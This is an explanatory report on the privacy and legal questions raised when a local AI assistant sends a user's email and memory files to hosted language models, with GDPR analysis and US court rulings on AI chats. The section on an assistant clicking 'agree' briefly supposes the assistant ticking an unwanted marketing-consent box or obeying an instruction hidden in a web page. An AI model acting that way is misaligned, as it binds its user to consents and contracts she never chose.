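# Consent and data jurisdiction when a personal AI tool sends user data to hosted language models

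## How a locally run assistant sends data to a hosted model

A locally run assistant is software on the user's device that gathers context, calls a language model and acts on the reply. It can read files, search a mailbox, run commands and keep notes between sessions. The model is often hosted, meaning that it runs on a company's servers and the assistant reaches it over the internet. That company is the model provider. Each time the assistant calls a hosted model, it sends text off the device, and that text can include anything the assistant has just read.

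A locally run assistant that sends user data to a hosted model raises several legal questions: what the user agreed to, who is responsible for the data, which companies the user should be told about, and which countries' laws apply. Few questions about consent or foreign law arise with a word processor that never goes online. The main legal reference point is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law.

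For example, Ana, a private individual in Madrid, runs an open-source assistant on her laptop. She has pasted the access key for her account with a US model provider into the assistant's settings. She asks the assistant to summarise 40 emails, including one from her doctor.

### What "local" covers

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that Ana might use. According to OpenClaw's *Where things live on disk*, its sessions, memory files, settings and working folder stay by default on the machine that runs the program. Messages to the model go to the provider's API, the interface through which one program calls another. If the user talks to the assistant through WhatsApp or Slack, those companies also store the messages. A user can also run OpenClaw on a remote computer instead of the laptop and connect from home, in which case the sessions are stored on the remote computer.

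In *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data*, Stanley, Verma and colleagues (2026) use the word "harness" for the software that connects a model to prompts, context and tools. They observe that the harness often runs in the user's own workspace, with access to the file system, while the model runs remotely. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, is an example. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, it runs locally and sends all user prompts and model outputs over the network.

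The fact that an AI tool runs in a desktop window is weak evidence that it processes data on the device. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, cites Microsoft's Copilot in the desktop versions of Word and Excel, where the AI work probably takes place on the company's servers. Other products handle simple requests on the device and send harder ones to the cloud. For those, EFF's *Privacy Considerations with AI Tools* suggests the crude test of disconnecting from the internet and seeing whether the feature still works.

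Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, describes the same range in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026). According to the guide, every part of an agent can be local or remote, and mixtures are normal, such as an application on the premises with part of its memory in the cloud. The AEPD wrote the guide for organisations and excluded domestic use, but the technical description also fits Ana's laptop.

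### One request, step by step

When Ana types her instruction, the assistant first builds a system prompt, a block of standing instructions and background that it sends along with her words. According to OpenClaw's *System prompt*, this block includes guidance on using tools, a list of available skills with their file paths, the user's time zone and a line about the computer and its operating system. OpenClaw then adds the contents of several files from the working folder. The two that matter most for privacy are USER.md, which holds information about the user, and MEMORY.md, a curated long-term summary. Both normally go to the model on every turn. More detailed daily notes usually stay on the disk until the model requests them.

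The assistant has to supply all this because, as the AEPD points out, a language model has no memory of its own; developers add memory as a separate component. As a result, if Ana once mentioned a medicine and the assistant saved that in MEMORY.md, the provider receives it again when she asks about train times.

The assistant's first call from the laptop sends the hosted model the instruction, the system prompt, the memory and descriptions of the available tools, but no emails. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes a loop in which the model never runs anything on its own. It returns a structured request, rather than a summary, that names a tool and its arguments, in this case something like "fetch the last 40 messages". The assistant runs that tool on the laptop to log in to Ana's mailbox and download the mail. It then sends the model a new request containing the messages from the first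 call, the model's reply and the tool's output.

That second call sends the doctor's email to the US provider. Ana did not select that email, and she may not have remembered it was there.

The loop continues as long as the model's replies contain tool requests. Anthropic runs web search and web fetching on its own servers rather than on the laptop, and one request from the assistant can set off several searches before an answer comes back. If the model looked up a drug the doctor had mentioned, the search would come from Anthropic's servers. Local tools can also send data to outside recipients. As Stanley and colleagues note, writing a file to cloud storage reveals it to the storage company, and sending an email reveals its contents to the email provider and the addressee. If Ana had asked for replies as well as a summary, the list of recipients would have grown with each message.

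When the summary arrives, the assistant displays it and may save part of it to memory. The assistant can then send the saved part out again with later requests.

Copies of the data also remain in logs on the local machine and at the provider. OpenClaw keeps transcripts in a database on the machine that runs it. Claude Code stores transcripts on the device in plain text for 30 days by default. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days by default. It keeps them longer where the law requires it or where OpenAI judges it reasonably necessary to prevent harm.

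Anthropic's published terms are less clear. One page gives 30 days as the standard retention period for Claude Code customers who use the API. *API and data retention* says that Anthropic does not retain conversation content by default, except for certain models that require 30 days, including Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic may keep content for up to two years if its safety systems flag it. Under either page, a customer using Fable 5.2 should expect 30-day retention, but the period for other models is unclear.

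The AEPD treats such logs as a separate risk because one model may serve many unrelated purposes, and its logs then contain personal information from all of them. Ana's provider could hold her tax questions and her doctor's email under the same account.

### How much text leaves the laptop

Models process text in tokens, which are short fragments of words. OpenClaw assumes about four characters per token, so it counts a 412-character entry as roughly 103 tokens. At that rate, forty 300-word emails, with some 64,000 characters including spaces, come to about 16,000 tokens. Spanish text would usually need somewhat more.

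By default, the assistant sends that text more than once. The API is stateless, so it keeps no conversation between calls, and according to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the client sends the full history with each request. If the assistant calls the model five times after the emails are on the laptop, it sends all 40 emails each time. Those calls might be to sort the messages, check a date in the calendar, open an attachment, draft the summary and save a note.

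5 calls × 16,000 tokens = 80,000 tokens

The laptop has sent 80,000 tokens of email to convey 16,000 tokens of content. It has sent the doctor's message, which is about 400 tokens long, five times.

The amount of data sent depends on when the assistant calls the model. If it fetched the emails in five batches of eight and called the model after each one, resending the earlier emails each time, the calls would carry 8, 16, 24, 32 and 40 emails. That makes 120 emails, or 48,000 tokens. The assistant would send the doctor's message five times if it was in the first batch, but only once if it was in the last.

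Memory files can add as many tokens as the emails. By default, OpenClaw limits the files it adds to each prompt to 60,000 characters in total, or about 15,000 tokens. Ana's files are probably much shorter, but files at the limit would add 90,000 tokens across all six calls, including the first, which contains no emails.

Once the doctor's message has entered a session, the assistant resends it with each of Ana's later requests, including those on other subjects, until she starts a new session or the assistant trims the history. Resending does not add recipients, since the same company gets the same text each time.

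Providers offer ways to avoid resending the whole conversation, but they then store it themselves between requests. With Anthropic's message threads, a beta feature, later requests carry only new messages, and Anthropic deletes a thread within an hour of its last use. OpenAI lets developers link a request to the previous response. It saves response objects for 30 days by default and still bills for all the earlier input. With either option, Ana's laptop would send about 16,000 tokens of email instead of 80,000.

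### Four setups and who receives the data

The tool maker is the person or company that writes the assistant, whether or not they receive the user's data. Ana has an own-key setup, in which she holds the account with the model provider and gives the assistant the key. In the other common setups, her emails would take a different route.

| Setup | Who receives the prompt with the emails | Who holds the account with the model provider |
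|---|---|---|
| Own-key setup, direct connection | The model provider | The user |
| Tool maker's relay | The tool maker, then the model provider | Usually the tool maker |
| Router | The router, then one of several model hosts | Usually the router |
| Fully local model | No outside company | Nobody |

With a direct connection, the tool maker can learn very little. The foundation behind OpenClaw receives a daily update check that includes the program's version, the operating system and the processor type. Users can turn this check off. OpenClaw states that the foundation never receives prompts, messages or keys.

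Requests made with a user's own API key may still pass through the tool vendor's servers. Raycast, a desktop launcher with AI features, routes requests through its own servers even when the user supplies a key for Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. It gives technical reasons, including a uniform interface to the different models. With an OpenRouter key, Raycast connects directly from the device. The coding tool Cursor also sends own-key requests through its backend, which does the final assembly of the prompt, according to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*. The code editor Zed sends own-key data directly to the provider, according to its *Subprocessor List*. The key determines whose account is charged, but entering it looks much the same in all three programs, so users have to read the documentation to find out which route their data takes.

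In a relay where the user does not supply an API key, the tool maker forwards the user's text to one or more model providers under its own contracts with them. The user may not be able to tell from the selected model which providers receive the text. For example, when customers use Zed's hosted models, Zed may send some requests, such as those for summarisation, to Anthropic even if the customer has selected another provider's model for the chat.

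A router receives a request and forwards it to one of several model hosts. By default, OpenRouter spreads requests across the hosts that offer a given model, favoring cheaper ones. Its default settings also allow backup hosts when the preferred one is unavailable, and hosts that collect data. OpenRouter itself does not store prompts or responses unless the user opts in or the content is flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, but each host has its own retention policy. If Ana used a router with its default settings, two of her five calls could go to different companies, each of which would receive all 40 emails.

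With a fully local model, the prompt stays on the machine. Programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run models this way on a reasonably modern computer. Running everything locally also changes the legal duties, but it does not stop all data from leaving the machine. EFF warns that a local model with access to web search can leak data to third parties through that tool, and a user who gives instructions over a chat app still sends them through the chat company's servers.

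Before Claude Code fetches a web page, it sends the site's hostname to Anthropic for a safety check, even when the user has connected the program to a model on another company's cloud. It doesn't send the full address or the page's contents, and users can disable the check. But the hostname alone could suggest a health concern if it belongs to a specialist clinic.

### Four terms from the GDPR

Personal data is any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. Ana's inbox contains a lot of it, and much of it is about other people. The AEPD specifically points out this feature of mailboxes when it discusses agents with email access.

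A controller decides why and how personal data is processed, and "processing" covers almost anything done with data, from collecting it to deleting it. A processor handles personal data on a controller's behalf, and a sub-processor is another processor it engages for that work. A company's role depends on what it does with particular data, so it can vary with the setup.

The GDPR permits the processing of personal data on six grounds, called legal bases, which include consent and performance of a contract. A company that relies on the contract basis does not need the user's consent for the processing that the contract requires.

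## Accepting terms of use and giving consent

When Ana opened her account with the US model provider, she entered an email address and clicked a button marked "Continue". According to the small print beneath the button, by continuing she agreed to the terms of use and acknowledged the privacy policy. The click probably formed a contract. It also gave the provider evidence that it had shown her a privacy notice. Although she consented to all of it in the everyday sense, her click was probably not consent as the GDPR defines it.

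### What one click does

US courts have developed detailed tests for online contracts, largely because companies ask them to enforce clauses that send customers' disputes to arbitration. If a company cannot show that a customer actually knew of its terms, it usually has to show that the page gave reasonably conspicuous notice of them and that the customer did something that unambiguously signalled agreement. Ticking a box next to the words "I agree" usually forms a contract, while merely browsing a site with a "Terms" link at the bottom usually does not. Ana's sign-up page falls between these two cases, and much of the litigation is about pages like it.

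Small differences in wording can decide these cases. In *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025), the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit refused to hold a customer of a fitness-class company to its terms, although several sign-up screens mentioned them. On one screen, the text stated that signing up meant agreeing to the terms, but the button read "Continue", and the majority did not think pressing it clearly signalled agreement. Ana's page used the same word in the sentence and on the button, which makes a contract more likely if the small print was legible. As a consumer in Spain, she could also rely on the EU's rules on unfair terms, which allow a court to strike out a clause even if she clearly accepted it.

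Acknowledging a privacy notice has much less effect. The GDPR requires a controller to tell Ana what it does with her data, whether or not she approves. Her acknowledgement is evidence that she received the notice, and does not make unlawful processing lawful. US companies often make the privacy policy part of the contract, which is one reason people confuse the two.

Consent under the GDPR is permission for a particular use of data, and it lasts only as long as the person wants it to. If Ana withdraws her consent, the provider has to stop any use of her data that relied on it. The provider cannot hold her to a notice period, as it might under a contract.

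### Ana's click under the GDPR

Article 4(11) of the GDPR defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of a person's wishes, made through a statement or a clear affirmative action. Article 7 adds rules on proving consent, presenting requests for it, withdrawing it and making a service conditional on it. If Ana's provider wanted to treat her click as consent to training its models on her prompts, it would have to meet these requirements.

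Clicking to accept the terms is ambiguous evidence of consent, because anyone who wanted an account would have clicked the same button. Leaving a default setting unchanged is even weaker evidence. In *Planet49* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice held that a pre-ticked box could not produce valid consent to cookies, since a user might never have noticed it. A setting that allows training on user data by default has the same problem.

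Consent also has to be specific to a purpose. If the policy behind Ana's click covered running the service, preventing fraud, sending marketing and training models, she could only accept or refuse all four together. For her consent to be informed, she needed to know at least who would control the data and for what purposes. The provider does not have to prove that she read this information, but it must present it in plain language. Under Article 7(2), a request for consent in a document that also covers other matters must stand out from them, or it is not binding. Ana's click most clearly fails this requirement, because training was mentioned only in a linked policy.

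Whether she agreed freely depends partly on what would have happened if she had refused. Under Article 7(4), it matters whether a service demands consent to processing it does not need. A provider can summarise 40 emails without training a model on them, so if she would have been denied an account for refusing training, her consent was probably not free.

The provider has the burden of proof under Article 7(1). A log of the click time and policy version would show that Ana clicked, but it would not fix the other defects.

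Finally, Article 7(3) requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it. Meeting this requirement takes some engineering in an assistant that calls several services. The AEPD suggests letting people set their consent by category of data, type of processing and recipient, and change it at any time, even where the agent works across several companies' data stores. Training poses a harder problem, because withdrawal applies only to future processing. In *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, a position paper on providers' data practices, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) note that users of xAI's Grok can switch training off but cannot remove data already used to train xAI's models.

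A request that met these conditions could be an unticked box, separate from the sign-up button, labelled "Use my conversations to train future models". If Ana ticked it, the provider could rely on her consent only for training, and she could withdraw it later by unticking the box in the same place.

The email from Ana's doctor requires more than this because it contains health data. A company that relies on consent to process health data, or to send data outside the EU, must obtain explicit consent. Ana would have to state her agreement to that particular use. She can consent only for herself, not for the people who wrote to her.

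### Why providers often use other legal bases

A provider that relied on consent for its whole service would have to meet all of these conditions for every user and stop processing a user's data whenever that user withdrew consent. The contract basis is simpler, since no company can summarise Ana's emails without processing them, but it is narrow. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court of Justice held that the processing must be objectively indispensable to the service the person signed up for. Processing the emails to produce the summary meets that test, but using them to train a future model almost certainly does not.

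For training and security, providers tend to rely on legitimate interests as their legal basis. The provider must identify its interest, show that the processing is necessary for it, and check that the person's interests and rights do not outweigh it. The AEPD accepts this basis for cybersecurity processing in agents if the processing is necessary and proportionate. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan et al., 2025) found that providers' policies commonly list legitimate interests among their legal bases.

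People can object to processing based on legitimate interests, which is why there is an opt-out switch. Ana's silence cannot count as consent, so "we train unless you opt out" would fail as a request for consent. It can still be lawful if the provider relies on legitimate interests and the switch gives users a real way to object. Regulators also check for themselves whether users' interests override the company's. Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million after finding that it had processed ChatGPT users' data without an adequate legal basis and told them too little about how their data was used. OpenAI said it would appeal.

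The GDPR prohibits processing health data, such as that in the doctor's email, unless one of a separate list of exceptions applies. Contract and legitimate interests are not on that list, so if the provider is a controller for the email, it also needs an exception such as Ana's explicit consent.

In India, a provider would have fewer options. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 offers two routes, consent with notice and "legitimate uses" (Darapaneni, K and D, 2026, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*). Legitimate uses, unlike legitimate interests, are a closed list, which includes state benefits, legal duties, medical emergencies and data that a person has volunteered for a stated purpose without objecting. A company cannot add to the list by arguing that its own interest outweighs the user's, and performance of a contract is not a general ground either.

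If Ana lived in Mumbai, a provider could argue that she had volunteered her emails to be summarised. Training is a different purpose, so the provider would need her consent. The Act requires consent to be given through a clear affirmative action, so an opt-out switch would not be enough. Under the timetable the Indian government announced in November 2025, these provisions take effect in May 2027.

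### Consumer terms and API terms

Large providers offer the same models under at least two sets of terms, one for consumer apps and one for businesses and developers who use the API. These terms differ most on training.

Anthropic used to promise consumers that it would not train on their conversations unless they reported material to it, but it reversed that default in September 2025. According to Mireshghallah and Li, users of the Free, Pro and Max plans had until 28 September to opt out of having their conversations and coding sessions used for training. Anthropic also raised the retention period from 30 days to five years for those who did not opt out. Customers on commercial terms kept their existing protection. The consumer policy of January 2026 has the same default. *Gen-AI Functions as an Interlocutor* (Langan, Herrera and Nugent, 2026) quotes it as allowing training on inputs and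 outputs "unless users opt out".

OpenAI also trains on consumer conversations by default, including those of ChatGPT Plus subscribers. It has not trained on API data by default since March 2023.

| | Consumer account | API account |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: training | Yes, unless the user opts out | No |
| Anthropic: usual retention | 30 days after an opt-out, otherwise five years | 30 days for some models, unclear for others |
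| OpenAI: training | Yes, unless the user opts out | No, unless the customer opts in |
| OpenAI: usual retention | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs |

Google's default for consumers is similar. Its Gemini app stores adult users' activity for 18 months unless they change the setting.

Opting out of training does not always prevent a provider from using or keeping a user's conversations. According to Mireshghallah and Li, a user who clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on a ChatGPT answer may let OpenAI use the whole conversation for training, even after opting out. In autumn 2025, Anthropic's terms allowed it to keep conversations attached to feedback for up to ten years, and safety scores for flagged conversations for up to seven years. Google kept chats that human reviewers had seen for up to three years, even if the user deleted them.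 A court can also order a provider to keep data for longer than its terms specify.

The terms also differ on disclosure. According to O'Melveny, a US law firm, Anthropic's consumer policy expressly allows for disclosing user data, while enterprise versions of the same tools come with assurances of confidentiality.

Ana's key belongs to an API account, so the API terms govern her emails even though she is a private person dealing with private matters. She could easily be misled if she read the provider's consumer privacy policy instead. As Tao and colleagues point out, Anthropic's policy excludes cases where it acts as a processor, such as when someone uses "an app that is powered on the back-end with Claude". The policy of DeepSeek, a Chinese provider, likewise excludes applications that developers build on its platform.

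Claude Code lets users sign in with a consumer subscription instead of an API key, and the choice affects whether Anthropic can train on their data. If Ana signed in with a Max plan, Anthropic could train on her sessions unless she opted out. It could not do so if she used an API key, even though the program and her prompt would be the same. A developer account doesn't guarantee that a company won't train on the data, however. Mistral, a French provider, has used free-tier inputs and outputs for training, but not those of paying customers.

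Using the assistant may mean accepting another contract. OpenClaw's open-source licence lets Ana use and copy the software, but it does not cover what the model provider does with her prompts. If the tool maker relays requests made with the user's own API key, as Raycast and Cursor do, its terms apply alongside the model provider's. The provider's promise not to train on API data does not bind a company that relays the text to it. A user who sends requests through a router has to consider both the router's terms and those of whichever host receives the request.

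### Whether people read what they accept

Few people are likely to read the terms before accepting them. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in a thousand shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it.

Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch then tested what people would accept without noticing. For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, first circulated in 2016, they asked 543 university students to join a fictitious social network. About three quarters skipped the privacy policy by using a quick sign-up option. The students spent an average of 51 seconds on terms of service that should have taken at least 15 minutes to read, and 98% missed a clause requiring them to give up their first-born child as payment. These were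 students joining a free service with little at stake, so people handing over medical records might take more care. But 98% is so high that a somewhat more careful group would still miss a great deal.

The evidence on AI tools is thinner. Tao and colleagues cite a survey of 211 users of conversational agents in which only 7%, or about 15 people, had opted out of training. Many participants misunderstood what opting out or requesting deletion would do. Some may not have opted out because they don't mind training, but the misunderstandings suggest that not all participants had made an informed choice.

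Tao and colleagues also examined what users would have to read. They collected 74 versions of privacy policies and 115 supplementary documents from 11 language-model companies in five countries, up to August 2025. The 74 policies came from nine of the companies. For the other two, Google and Meta, the researchers used only the AI-specific supplements because the companies' general policies cover far more than AI.

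The language-model policies averaged 3,346 words, 53.6% more than the 2019 average for general software. That comparison probably exaggerates the effect of AI, because the policies are less than 5% longer than the 3,200-word average the paper gives for popular software in 2018. Most of the gap with general software may come from comparing large, closely watched companies with a sample that includes many small ones.

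The reading level is less open to this objection, though it also uses a 2019 baseline. The median Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which converts sentence and word length into a US school grade, rose from 14.8 in 2023 to 15.7 in 2025, compared with 13.2 for general software in 2019. A score above 14 corresponds to the later years of university. The formula does not measure whether a sentence makes legal sense, so it may understate the difficulty. Tao and colleagues also found that about 75% of sentences in the 2025 policies contained at least one vague word such as "might" or "sometimes", down from 81% in 2023.

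Anthropic's policy averaged 3,768 words, which would take an ordinary reader about 15 minutes to read. The company had also published 27 supplementary privacy documents, 24 of them help articles. OpenAI published 22 versions of its policy between February 2021 and June 2025, about one every ten weeks. Even if Ana had studied the policy when she signed up, her knowledge would soon have been out of date.

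These findings matter most for the GDPR's conditions that consent be "informed" and requested in "plain language". Contract law is less strict, since a person can be bound by terms they never opened. US courts have recently had to decide whether an unread privacy policy can also determine how much confidentiality a user may expect.

### United States v. Heppner

Bradley Heppner, a financial services executive, learned in 2025 that he was the target of a federal fraud investigation. Without instruction from his lawyers, he used Claude to prepare reports on the likely charges and his possible defences, and later shared the contents with them. When FBI agents searched his home that November, they seized about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude. His lawyers claimed attorney-client privilege, the US rule that protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for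 the purpose of legal advice.

Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, rejected the claim. The New York federal judge relied on three grounds:

- Claude is not a lawyer, so these were not communications between a client and a lawyer. Rakoff considered this enough to dispose of the claim.
- The exchanges were not confidential. Under Anthropic's privacy policy of February 2025, the company collected inputs and outputs, used them to train Claude and could disclose personal data to third parties, including government regulators, even without a subpoena. Heppner therefore had no reasonable expectation of confidentiality.
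- Heppner was not seeking legal advice from Claude at his lawyers' direction. Rakoff thought this a closer call. If the lawyers had told him to use Claude, it might arguably have counted as their agent.

Heppner also invoked the work product doctrine, which protects material prepared for litigation. Rakoff rejected that claim too, because Heppner's lawyers had not asked for the documents and the documents did not reflect their strategy at the time.

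Rakoff's inference from the privacy policy has the widest consequences for other users. He wrote that users of Claude "consent" to the policy, but he did not examine what Heppner had seen or clicked. Under the *Chabolla* test, a court would have to examine that before enforcing a contract, and merely accepting the policy would fall well short of GDPR consent. But Rakoff was deciding whether Heppner could reasonably expect secrecy, and a published notice can bear on that even if nobody validly consented to it.

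The FBI found the chats at Heppner's home; Anthropic did not hand them over. The disclosure clause counted against him only as evidence of what he could have expected. Locally run assistants can leave similar records, such as Claude Code's transcripts.

The opinion's treatment of training is weak. The law firm Cahill's *SDNY Judge Finds Criminal Defendant’s Case Strategy Communications with Gen AI Tool* notes that the court did not address the possibility that a user might opt out. Anthropic's promise not to train on consumers' conversations by default also lasted until September 2025. The opinion dates Heppner's chats only to 2025, so he may have written some or all of them while that promise still held. If so, the general statement that Anthropic used such data for training described his position poorly. The disclosure clause would still have counted against him.

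In *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, published by Lawfare, Curl and Kshirsagar (2026) agree with the result in Heppner but not with its reasoning on confidentiality. They argue that Rakoff should have stopped once he found that Claude was not a lawyer. Google Workspace and Microsoft 365 have terms similar to Anthropic's, so the same reasoning could threaten privilege for any document that a client stores online. They also cite a 2024 ruling by the federal appeals court that covers New York, which held that Google's terms of service did not extinguish a defendant's reasonable expectation of privacy in his emails as against the government. They want courts to ask whether the client prepared the material for a lawyer, whether it reveals privileged communications, and whether the client took reasonable steps to keep it confidential.

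The studies of reading habits support part of this criticism. If almost nobody opens a policy, the policy is poor evidence of what a particular user actually expected. A defender of Rakoff can reply that the legal standard is what a user could reasonably expect, and that people cannot improve their legal position by not reading it.

Langan and colleagues defend the ruling on a different ground. They argue that training sets AI services apart from cloud storage, because researchers have extracted passages of training data from language models, including long stretches of books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A distinctive statement in a user's prompt could, in theory, reappear in a later model's answer to someone else. They concede that the risk may be very small. Books are also easier to extract than private chats, because a book can appear many times in training data and a chat usually appears once.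 Their argument is weak where the provider does not train on the user's data, as with an API account or a consumer who has opted out.

### Other rulings on AI chats

*Heppner* does not bind other courts, and two magistrate judges have ruled the other way in civil cases. On 10 February 2026, the day Rakoff first announced his decision from the bench, a court in Michigan ruled in *Warner v. Gilbarco* that a woman representing herself did not have to produce her exchanges with ChatGPT. The court reasoned that AI programs are "tools, not persons", so using one is not disclosure to an adversary. *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes on Whether AI-Generated Materials Warrant Work Product*, from the law firm Paul, Weiss, suggests that later cases are likely to depend on whether the court treats AI as a tool or a third party.

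Some of the disagreement comes from differences in the facts. Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco* argues that the two courts applied the same principles. Heppner had lawyers but acted without them, while the Michigan plaintiff represented herself. *Warner* was also a civil case, and the federal civil rules protect material that a party prepares for litigation, with or without a lawyer.

The rulings on confidentiality are harder to reconcile. In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc*, Colorado magistrate judge Dominguez Braswell (2026) accepted that public AI systems collect user data for training and other purposes, but held that this does not eliminate all expectation of privacy, since nearly all electronic communication passes through some third party. The judge also noted that chatbots invite people to confide in them, and that people often do not understand what happens to the information afterwards.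 Mintz's *Three Courts, No Consensus* (2026) treats the decision as a rejection of Rakoff's reasoning on confidentiality.

Yet the provider's terms mattered in the Colorado case too. The plaintiff, Archie Morgan, had apparently put the defendant's confidential documents into an AI tool, and Dominguez Braswell ordered him to name it. She also barred him from entering such documents into mainstream tools, including the standard versions of ChatGPT and Claude. According to Mondaq's *AI on Trial*, the order permits only services that let the user delete all confidential data on request and whose provider is contractually forbidden to train on the inputs or disclose them to third parties.

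An own-key setup would not automatically meet that standard. A typical API contract meets the condition on training but may not meet the one on deletion. Mireshghallah and Li quote Anthropic as stating in 2025 that it did not support "ad hoc deletion" for paying API customers. Scheduled deletion after 30 days does not satisfy a requirement to delete on request. A litigant with an assistant like Ana's would have to check the deletion clause, and probably negotiate it, before letting the assistant read the other side's documents.

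### When the assistant clicks "agree"

Ana's assistant can also accept terms itself. Suppose she asks it to book an appointment at a new clinic. The clinic's web form has one box for its terms of use and another for marketing emails, and the assistant ticks both.

In the United States, Ana would probably have a contract with the clinic. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, software can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. Federal law also requires that the software's action be legally attributable to the person it would bind. That condition is easy to meet when Ana asked for the booking and the clinic requires its terms for every booking. It is harder if the assistant bought a subscription she never wanted, or followed a malicious instruction hidden in a web page.

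GDPR consent is harder to delegate, because it has to indicate the wishes of the person whose data is being used. Ana wanted an appointment and had expressed no wish about marketing emails. She could give useful instructions in advance, such as "refuse all optional tracking", since refusing needs no legal formality. An instruction to accept any request that blocks the booking would not work as consent, because when she gave it she could not have known which companies would ask or what they would want to do with her data.

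The AEPD warns that an agent might give consent or enter into contracts on a user's behalf in exchange for access to a service such as a news site. This could happen by mistake or because of an attack, and could create relationships between the user and new controllers. The AEPD accepts that such relationships can be legitimate if the user is not mistaken about who the other party is and the agent cannot give consent automatically without some form of control. Where the processing calls for it, the AEPD also recommends requiring an express action by the user before data goes to third parties.

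These recommendations place no duty on Ana as a private user. But the clinic must be able to prove that she consented to the marketing emails. Its log would contain a ticked box and a time, which could look the same whether Ana or her assistant had ticked it. An assistant that stopped at the second box and showed her who was asking for her consent and what it covered would give both her and the clinic a better record.

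## Who is responsible for the data: user, tool maker and model provider

The clinic is the controller for Ana's contact details, so it has to prove that she agreed to marketing emails. It is harder to say who is responsible when her AI assistant sends the doctor's email to the US model provider, because Ana gave the instruction, the tool maker wrote the code that builds the prompt, and the provider decided how long to keep what it receives.

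### The controller test

Article 4(7) of the GDPR defines a controller as whoever decides, "alone or jointly with others", the "purposes and means" of the processing, meaning why and how the data is processed. Guidelines that the EU's data protection regulators adopted in 2021 reserve decisions about the essential means for the controller: which data to use, about whom, for how long, and who gets access. A processor can choose the software, hardware and detailed security measures without becoming a controller.

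A contract that calls the provider a processor is evidence of its role but does not settle it, because the test depends more on facts than on labels. Under Article 28(10), a processor that determines the purposes and means of processing becomes a controller for that processing. The same company can therefore be a processor when it answers a prompt and a controller when it keeps the prompt to train a model.

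Software cannot be a controller. Inside Privacy's *Spanish supervisory authority issues detailed guidance on agentic AI and GDPR compliance* explains that an agent may carry out an operation on its own, but the law attributes the operation to whoever deploys the agent and sets its purposes. The UK regulator, the ICO, takes the same position. Its representative Richard Nevinson told companies that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). Ana did not pick out the doctor's email, but the assistant fetched it to carry out her instruction.

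Parties that together decide why and how personal data are processed are joint controllers. The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted this definition broadly. In *Fashion ID* (2019), the Facebook "Like" button on an online clothing shop's site sent visitors' data to Facebook whether or not they clicked it. The Court held that the shop was a joint controller for collecting and transmitting the data, even though it never saw them, but not for what Facebook did with them afterwards. Joint controllers must agree on who handles which duties, but people can exercise their rights against any of them.

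### The household exemption

Article 2(2)(c) of the GDPR excludes an individual's processing of personal data if it is part of a "purely personal or household activity". Recital 18, in the GDPR's explanatory preamble, gives correspondence, keeping addresses and social networking as examples. The activity must have no connection with professional or commercial work.

Two Court of Justice rulings on the same words in an earlier directive set the main limits on the household exemption. Bodil Lindqvist, who taught catechism in a Swedish parish, built web pages at home about herself and 18 colleagues. One page mentioned that a colleague had hurt her foot and was working half-time. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the Court held that the exemption did not cover the pages because an indefinite number of people could read them online. Her lack of a commercial aim made no difference.

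František Ryneš fixed a camera to his family home in the Czech Republic after several attacks on it. The camera also filmed the public footpath and the entrance to the house opposite, and the footage helped the police identify two suspects. The Court held in *Ryneš* (2014) that filming even part of a public space was directed outwards from the private setting and so was not "purely" personal. Ryneš therefore had to comply with data protection law, although his interest in protecting his family could still justify the filming.

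Part of the *Ryneš* judgment helps Ana. The Court accepted that correspondence and address books stay within the exemption even if they incidentally concern other people's private lives, as an inbox always does.

The exemption applies to the individual, not to the companies behind the service. Under Recital 18, the GDPR still applies to "controllers or processors which provide the means" for household processing. Even if Ana is exempt, her provider still has to secure the data and comply with the other rules for its role, whether controller or processor.

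The most recent European text on this division is the *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body in which the EU's national regulators agree common positions. The EDPB adopted the statement in October 2026 and describes its views as preliminary. The statement's examples of exempt use include sharing a photo with one friend and using the glasses for personal translation in a private context. Translation is closer to Ana's summary, since in both cases an AI service processes other people's words so that one person can understand them.

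### Six cases

These are the likely results for the prompt and the reply in six common situations. In every case, a provider that trains on the data for its own purposes is a controller for that training.

| Case | User or tool maker | Model provider |
|---|---|---|
| Ana summarises her own mail | Ana is exempt | Disputed |
| Ana posts the summary publicly | Ana is a controller for the post | Disputed, as before |
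| A freelancer processes client files | The freelancer is a controller, or a processor for the client | Processor or sub-processor |
| An employee uses a personal account for work | The employer is normally the controller | Probably a controller, without the employer's authority |
| An open-source tool maker receives no prompts | The tool maker has no role for the prompts | Depends on the user |
| A tool maker relays every prompt | The tool maker is a processor for business users; disputed for private users | Often a sub-processor for business users; disputed for private users |

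A regulator would have a weak case for denying Ana the household exemption for her own mail because the emails go to a company abroad. It could argue that this directs her processing outwards, like the camera in *Ryneš*, but that camera recorded people in a public space, whereas Ana is reading emails that people sent her. Most private email already passes through a company's servers, so if using a service provider ended the exemption, very little online correspondence would qualify, even though Recital 18 expressly includes online activity.

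If the same mailbox also contained work emails, she could not rely on the exemption when the assistant searched messages from customers. The activity must be "purely" personal, even if most of the mailbox is private.

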